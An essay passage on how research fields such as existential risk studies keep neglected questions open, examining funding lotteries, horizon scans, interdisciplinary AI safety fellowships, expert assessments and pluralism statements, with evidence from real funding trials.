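The question of nuclear winter had no such ending in 1994. A funder could have seen this by asking what had changed since the last serious study. The Soviet Union had collapsed, which made a large war less likely and was a fair reason to do less research. But nobody had found a flaw in the theory that removed the danger, and thousands of warheads remained. Paying two or three people to maintain the climate models would have cost little compared with rebuilding the subject later. As in the models of scientists choosing between two drugs, a group that stops trying an option also stops learning about it.

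A surviving minority can do much more if it has data that others can use. The climate models behind the 2007 revival were built mainly to study global warming. Nobody had a similar reason to measure how much flammable material there is in Lahore or Mumbai, which is one reason the dispute remains unresolved. Before a team closes down, it should therefore leave its data, code and failed attempts where others can find them, because doing so takes little effort then and is often impossible ten years later.

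It also helps if the people who keep a question open say exactly what they do not know, since "more research is needed" is true of nearly every question. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller answered Sagan by saying that there were too many uncertainties to know how nuclear war would affect the climate. He was right about the uncertainties, but he did not say what researchers could measure. The National Academies' list is much more useful, because a researcher can start work on a single item, such as how rubble burns.

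Some questions stay open because the people arguing about them find the argument useful. Several scientists who modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan ended their papers by calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, while defenders of the arsenals can point to every remaining doubt about the predicted cooling. If each side would recommend the same policy whether the cooling was 1.6°C or nothing, another climate simulation will not settle their disagreement. It could still be useful to someone deciding how much food to store.

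Careers can have the same effect. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a hazard can usually think of another study, and her colleagues may be the only people qualified to say it is unnecessary. It is awkward but fair to ask researchers in advance what result would persuade them to stop. Astronomers had a figure for this before their search began. A group working on gradual disempowerment could, for example, agree to move to other questions if ordinary people's influence over budgets and laws has not fallen after ten years of heavy automation.

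## Measures meant to keep research broad

When a field closes a question, the people and money this frees don't automatically go to a neglected one. The same reviewers, employers and mentors decide what comes next, usually with the same reasons for caution. Funders and researchers have tried several ways to change these decisions, and have tested funding lotteries most carefully.

### How a funding lottery works

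A funding lottery awards some grants by random draw among proposals that pass a quality check. It is meant to counter reviewers' tendency to give highly novel proposals low scores. In one common version, reviewers reject the unsound proposals, fund the few that are clearly best, and enter the rest in the draw.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can pay for 20. Reviewers reject 40, fund 10 outright, and enter the other 50 in a lottery for the remaining 10 grants, each with a 20% chance. If 15 of the 100 proposals are unusual, and reviewers reject 6 of those, fund 1 outright and enter 8 in the lottery, the funder can expect to support 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 unusual projects. If reviewers instead reject 12 of the unusual proposals, still fund 1 and enter only 2 in the lottery, the expected number is 1.4. A lottery among all 100 proposals would give 3. The lottery helps only the unusual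 ideas that pass the quality check, so a funder who wants more of them has to tell reviewers to reject proposals for being unsound, not for being unusual.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* traces the argument for lotteries to a disagreement about what peer review is for. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1962 that reviewers look for scientific value, plausibility and originality, and that the more original a project is, the harder its plausibility is to judge. He was willing to lose an occasional good idea to keep out cranks. The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks the priority should be reversed, because losing a rare breakthrough does far more harm than funding some projects that lead nowhere.

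### Avin's simulations

Avin tested the idea by adding a funding body to Weisberg and Muldoon's grid, where each square is a possible project and its height is the importance of the result. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist competes for a new one against newcomers, who propose projects at random places on the grid. About one applicant in five succeeds. The main funding rules were:

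- peer review, which funds the most important projects but can only judge those within two squares of past or present work;
- a lottery among all applicants;
- permanent funding for the original scientists;
- "triage", which gives half the money to the best familiar projects and draws lots among unfamiliar ones for the other half;
- an ideal funder who knows the true importance of every project.

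The limit of two squares comes from the study by Boudreau and others, in which proposals' scores fell sharply once more than about 70% of their key terms were new. Avin also let discoveries change the grid, so that repeating a finished project gains nothing, and a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable but creates a new hill elsewhere.

After 50 simulated years on grids of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery had produced results of much greater total importance than peer review had. When discoveries changed the grid in all these ways, the lottery and triage did about as well as the ideal funder. Triage stayed ahead of peer review even when reviewers could see four or five squares away. Peer review did badly because it kept sending scientists to places near earlier successes, where much of the value was already gone.

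The size of the grid matters, though. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which describes a similar model, reports that choosing by past success does slightly better than chance on small grids. A donor choosing between work on grain reserves, arms control and AI has a large grid, but a programme that compares ways of testing one kind of chatbot may have a small one, and its reviewers can probably judge most of the proposals.

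The least realistic assumption is that newcomers appear at random places. Real applicants propose what their supervisors taught them, and a lottery can choose only among the proposals it receives. The scientists in the model are also equally able, and no project does harm. A lottery for research on pathogens or AI attacks would need a safety check before the draw, which would take some of the time the draw saves. Each comparison averages only five runs. Avin warns against basing policy on one idealised model, and in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* he calls the models in this literature "fairly abstract".

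The lotteries that funders actually run also leave much less to chance than the one in the model. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, simulated several kinds of lottery and found that those used only to break ties hardly differ from ordinary peer review. When some favoured proposals bypass the draw, the results depend heavily on how the funder arranges the bypass.

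### What happened when funders tried it

The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced its Explorer Grants in 2013. According to *Mavericks and Lotteries*, two more programmes added a lottery in 2017, and all three aimed to encourage novel ideas. One of the 2017 programmes was the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" in Germany, which paid up to €120,000 for risky research in science and engineering.

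Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the foundation's procedure. Staff cut each round to between 80 and 120 proposals, and a jury that did not know the applicants' names chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the proposals the jury considered fundable into a real lottery drum and drew an equal number, with its legal adviser watching. This gave it two groups of projects to compare.

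About 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and the groups produced similar numbers of patents. This is encouraging, but the groups were small. If each had 70 projects, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8 percentage points about a third of the time, so a real difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. The lottery drum also contained the jury's own favourites. If any of these were counted as drawn projects, the groups would look more alike.

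DORA, which promotes better ways of assessing research, reports in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* that the draw led to more grants for early-career researchers and minority subject areas. Few other trials have any data on subject areas. Women submitted one in six of the successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards. The mix of applicants stayed much the same, according to DORA, so the draw probably caused a good part of these changes.

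The British Academy's lottery seems to have worked differently. Since 2022, the academy has awarded its humanities and social science grants of up to £10,000 by drawing lots among all the proposals that pass its quality check. Applications rose by 32% in the first year (British Academy, *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*, 2023). By early 2025 they were about 70% higher than before the lottery (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025), and around 60% passed the check.

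Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of award holders before the lottery trial, and 19% of applicants and 17% of award holders afterwards. The ratio of their share of awards to their share of applications hardly changed, going from 85% to 89%, so they won more grants mainly because more of them applied.

An earlier analysis by Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke had suggested the same. They looked at previous funding rounds and found that a random draw would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*. They could not see from old data that announcing a lottery would change who applied.

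*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared applicants to the partially randomised scheme with applicants to two of the academy's fellowships, which helps separate the effect of the lottery from general trends in who applies for grants. It found about 500 more applicants a year, with increases in every group examined and a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the academy, so it would be good for an outside team to repeat the analysis.

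None of this shows that the academy now funds more varied questions. Its chief executive, Hetan Shah, said that ideas that "go against the stream" were more likely to win support, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), but that is only his impression. Thomas and colleagues mention only a potential to broaden the "diversity of ideas". The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the resulting research.

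The academy hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors, but the extra applicants add to it because every new proposal still needs a quality check. If ranking a proposal takes three hours and a simple pass-or-fail check takes two, ranking 600 proposals would take 1,800 hours, while checking 1,100 would take 2,200. Applicants also spend time on their proposals, and unless the budget grows, more of them will get no funding.

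Funders can also use a lottery to test whether grants make any difference. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who had reached the draw for New Zealand's grants, for an average of 3.8 years. Because chance decided who got the money, the winners and losers should have been alike in other respects. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 1.39. The money may have reduced output by a third or raised it by almost 40%, so the trial was too small to tell whether funding helped. It also compared funding with no funding, so it could not show whether a lottery chooses better projects than peer review does.

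These funders are all large and respected. Dagmar Simon, who helped evaluate the Volkswagen programme, thinks universities accepted its lottery grants as equal to others mainly because of the foundation's reputation, and that they might have treated a lesser-known funder's grants differently. This could be a problem for a small existential risk fund, whose grantees may already find it hard to persuade a department that their subject is serious.

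Another way to spread money is baseline funding, which gives every scientist a small, steady sum. With £1 million and 100 scientists, a funder could give each of them £10,000, or draw lots for ten grants of £100,000. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, extends Avin's model to compare the two. Baseline funding should suit slow research, because scientists don't have to win another grant to continue, but £10,000 is too little to pay for a climate model.

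### Searching for missing questions

A horizon scan is an organised search for issues that few people have noticed. It is meant to find questions that are missing from everyone's list, which a lottery cannot do. Usually, each participant submits a few issues, and everyone scores all of them in private. The group then discusses the highest-scoring issues, looking for reasons to doubt them, and everyone scores again.

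Dal Prá and others published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks in 2024. Florian Jehn, who took part in the scan, writes in his review *What could go wrong?* (Existential Crunch) that 32 scientists submitted 96 issues and reduced them to the 15 that a majority thought most important. Some of the 15 are far from the field's usual subjects. They include governments too indebted and distrusted to respond to a crisis, the destruction of a few hubs on which world trade depends, and satellite collisions that could make low orbits unusable.

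Four of the 15 directly concern AI: its use in nuclear command, in making biological weapons, in autonomous weapons, and in producing convincing falsehoods. None is about an AI system that pursues its own goals, presumably because that danger is no longer considered overlooked. So the scan broadened the range of questions about AI as well as the range of hazards.

The list is less novel than it might be. Avin and colleagues had already used one item, the rapid warming that would follow if geoengineering suddenly stopped, as an example in their 2018 classification. Food system failures already had their own literature. Two other items, on declining respect for accurate information and on AI and the truth, overlap a good deal.

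Voting may be part of the reason. Suppose one of the 32 scientists knows of a serious danger and scores it 100 out of 100, while the other 31 have never heard of it and score it 40. Its average is (100 + 31 × 40)/32, or about 42. An issue that everyone finds moderately worrying and scores at 60 will beat it. The specialist can try to persuade the others in discussion, but only if the issue scores well enough to be discussed. A scan could protect such issues by letting each participant save one from elimination. The 81 issues that Dal Prá's group dropped may well be a better place to look for neglected questions than the 15 it kept.

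The content of a list of risks depends heavily on how people compile it. Jehn's review describes one by Sepasspour, who looked for the risks mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports. The eight that came out, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, are the ones anyone in the field would have named. Tähtinen and others instead used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to list 153 possible crises, including poor access to broadband. Their list is too long to act on. A scan has the difficult task of finding new risks while keeping the list short enough to use, and it takes a few days of many experts' time.

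Studies of catastrophic risk are scattered over many journals, and software can help researchers find them. In 2020 Shackelford and others described a bibliography that combined crowdsourcing with machine learning. People read abstracts and marked whether each was relevant to existential or global catastrophic risk. Software trained on their decisions then predicted which other publications were relevant, so that readers could check the most likely ones first.

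Suppose there are 10,000 new abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and the software ranks 90 of those in its top 1,000. Readers who check only the top 1,000 skip nine-tenths of the abstracts but miss ten relevant papers. Those ten will probably be the most unusual, because the software was trained on papers that people had already recognised as relevant. Reading a few hundred low-ranked abstracts at random would show what kind of work it misses. The bibliography makes existing research easier to find, but it can't reveal questions on which nobody has published.

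### Researchers from other disciplines

Some programmes try to weaken disciplinary barriers by paying outsiders to work on AI safety. The PIBBSS fellowship, which began in 2022, recruits people who study complex behaviour in nature and society, such as neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists and economists, and pairs each with a mentor in AI safety for a few months. Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at the company Conjecture in the same year, looked for people who might develop their own approaches to alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much larger, with an initial £15 million. It offers grants of up to £1 million and invites applications from fields such as cryptography, game theory, complexity theory and cognitive science.

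These programmes could broaden the methods researchers use or the problems they study. When a mentor chooses a fellow's project, the fellow brings a new method to an old question. The Alignment Project likewise invites work on a published list of research areas, so a complexity theorist who wins a grant may bring new mathematics to a problem that the institute has already defined. Such work is useful, but it does not identify new problems. An incubator like Refine gives newcomers more freedom to restate the problem, but they may spend months rediscovering difficulties that people in the field know well.

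The best reason to expect good results from short fellowships comes from the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died, outsiders entered their subfields and wrote unusually well-cited papers. But those outsiders already had laboratories and chose how to enter the subfield. A fellow with a three-month stipend has neither advantage, and may have to return to a department that gives her no credit for the work.

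Success is also hard to define. A biologist who stays in AI safety may gradually adopt the questions of the people around her. If she returns to biology, she may interest some of her old colleagues in AI safety questions, or she may drop the subject. Counting how many fellows stay does not distinguish between these outcomes. No published study seems to compare the questions that participants went on to study with those of similar applicants whom the programmes turned down. The Alignment Project started only in 2025, so most of its grants have had little time to produce results.

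### Shared assessments

In a shared assessment, many experts judge the same evidence together. This could counter the influence of a few donors and institutes by giving governments and new researchers an account of the dangers that doesn't come from one community.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from around the world rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks in late 2025. They did this over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the main result is that many of the risks could have catastrophic outcomes. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, so the experts had to compare subjects that AI ethics and AI safety researchers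 usually consider separately.

An assessment can also narrow attention. People given a list of 24 risks to rate will not add a twenty-fifth unless someone asks them to. The way the organisers summarise the answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose a tenth of the experts give a risk a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest give it 2%. The average is 5.8% but the median is 2%, so a reader who sees only the median will not know that a sizeable minority is alarmed. Seeing a summary may also lead that minority to lower its estimates in the next round, whether or not anyone has answered its arguments. Publishing all the answers takes little effort and lets readers see the disagreement, but it does not stop the minority from lowering its estimates for this reason.

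The International AI Safety Report is a larger project of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, which came out in February 2026. It does not recommend policies. Because it summarises research, a danger that few papers study will tend to get few pages, much as severe warming did in the climate panel's reports.

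Consensus can broaden research when it concerns what nobody knows, although consensus on which risks are largest tends to concentrate work. The National Academies' committee on nuclear war spent much of its report on what scientists do not know. A 2023 United Nations report, which Jehn's review also describes, started from an official list of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. These included harmful algal blooms and faults in networks of connected devices, which rarely appear on the field's own lists. Both assessments addressed questions that could not be answered by repeating the usual list of risks.

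### Commitments to pluralism

Researchers in the field have also argued openly about how varied it should be. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2022) asks, among other things, how scholars should choose which risks to prioritise, whether the field can have a coherent scientific approach, and how greater diversity might help it. It tries to explain why people would answer these questions differently, rather than offering definitive answers.

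A year later, 18 researchers signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) after a joint workshop of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. They included Sandberg, Jehn, and two of the three people who wrote the seven questions, Maas and Beard. The signatories argue that the evidence is too sparse to justify a single approach, that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have had alone, that reducing risk takes broad political coalitions, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. They want more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies. They also want more people to decide what gets support, which would make the field less dependent on a few funders.

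The signatories admit that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. These drawbacks are substantial if a dangerous technology is close.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained mainly that the statement was vague. One asked for a list of neglected things that deserve another look and a list of those that should stay neglected. Another argued that the statement needs a criterion for which differences to include, because everyone favours some kinds of diversity and opposes others. The statement calls differences "a strength", this critic noted, but its supporters would not welcome racists. The same critic suspected that calls for diversity were attempts to move effective altruism to the political left. Gideon Futerman, the statement's main author, denied this and said that the statement was about the whole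 field and did not aim at any one political programme.

The demand for a criterion is fair. Futerman said the statement was deliberately vague, to open a discussion, but his replies to critics are more useful. He suggested studying vulnerability and exposure more, mapping how disasters trigger each other, and finding out which organisations create the most risk and how to limit their power to do so. He also wanted a political theory of existential risk based on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. He claimed that if researchers on geoengineering and on AI had talked to each other more, they would have considered pausing AI development much earlier. This is plausible, because people had been trying to stop outdoor geoengineering tests since at least 2011, but it can't be tested.

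A commenter familiar with the Cambridge centre said that even in an institution that welcomes unorthodox views, the more assertive groups become its public face and crowd out the quieter ones. An open invitation may therefore mostly help people who would have been heard anyway. Futerman agreed this was a problem and hoped that spreading out control of the money would help.

Signing the statement required little, which was also its weakness. The signatories did not promise a sum of money, a number of posts or a deadline for change, so no one could say they had failed to keep it. The statement may still have encouraged individual researchers.

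### Scarce people and varied questions

A field with few researchers can spread them across too many topics to make progress on any. Suppose there are 60 researchers and a topic needs at least 8 to make progress. If they divide evenly among 5 topics, each team has 12 people, which is enough, but with 20 topics each team has only 3.

This is a good argument against turning every neglected question into a permanent programme, but a first look needs far fewer people. If one researcher spends three months on each of the 20 topics, the survey takes 5 person-years, about 8% of the field's working time for one year. The field can then put teams on the best few. Taking on outsiders can also ease the shortage, since an anthropologist who studies how communities respond to disasters would probably never have done interpretability research, though she still uses grant money and a mentor's time.

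Another objection is that demographically varied researchers do not necessarily ask varied questions. Two economists from different continents may have read the same textbooks and want to publish in the same journals, while a volcanologist and a lawyer who are both white men may have almost no questions in common. The British Academy's results are about applicants' ethnicity and universities, so they can't show whether the research questions became more varied. Fairness may still be a good reason to widen access to grants, but a funder that wants different questions should measure how much the questions differ. The academy already holds the proposals from before and after 2022 and could compare how similar their subjects and methods are.

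A person's background probably matters most when it affects what they have seen. Someone who has lived through a famine or a long power outage may know which parts of a recovery plan would fail. That knowledge will change the research only if they can choose the question. If they join a project whose methods and aims are already fixed, they make the team more varied without changing its agenda.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

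The measures below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one broadens the questions people study. A measure may be worth doing for other reasons. Long-term grants to individuals probably belong above all of them, because Howard Hughes investigators moved into new topics more often.

| Rank | Remedy | Cause it acts on | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funding lotteries | Cautious reviewers | More minority subjects funded in one German programme; more applicants in Britain | Extra proposals to write and check |
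| 2 | Cross-disciplinary programmes | Disciplinary barriers | Indirect, from outsiders in the life sciences | Stipends, mentors' time, career risk |
| 3 | Horizon scans | Questions missing from every list | Lists with some unfamiliar items; no record of research that followed | Days of many experts' time |
| 4 | Shared assessments | Influence of a few donors and institutes | Mixed; some widen attention and some narrow it | Large teams of experts |
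| 5 | Machine-assisted bibliography | Scattered literature | Makes papers easier to find | Reading and labelling abstracts |
| 6 | Statements on pluralism | Shared assumptions | None beyond the discussion they started | Very little, unless people act on them |

Lotteries rank first by a clear margin, but mostly because funders kept records and had something to compare. The order of the next three measures is debatable. Horizon scans could easily move up to second if someone showed that the items they listed later attracted researchers. The measures also depend on one another. A scan can identify a question that falls outside every discipline, and a fellowship can pay someone to work on it for a few months. That researcher will then need a grant, and a lottery would improve her chances if the reviewers have never heard of the subject.
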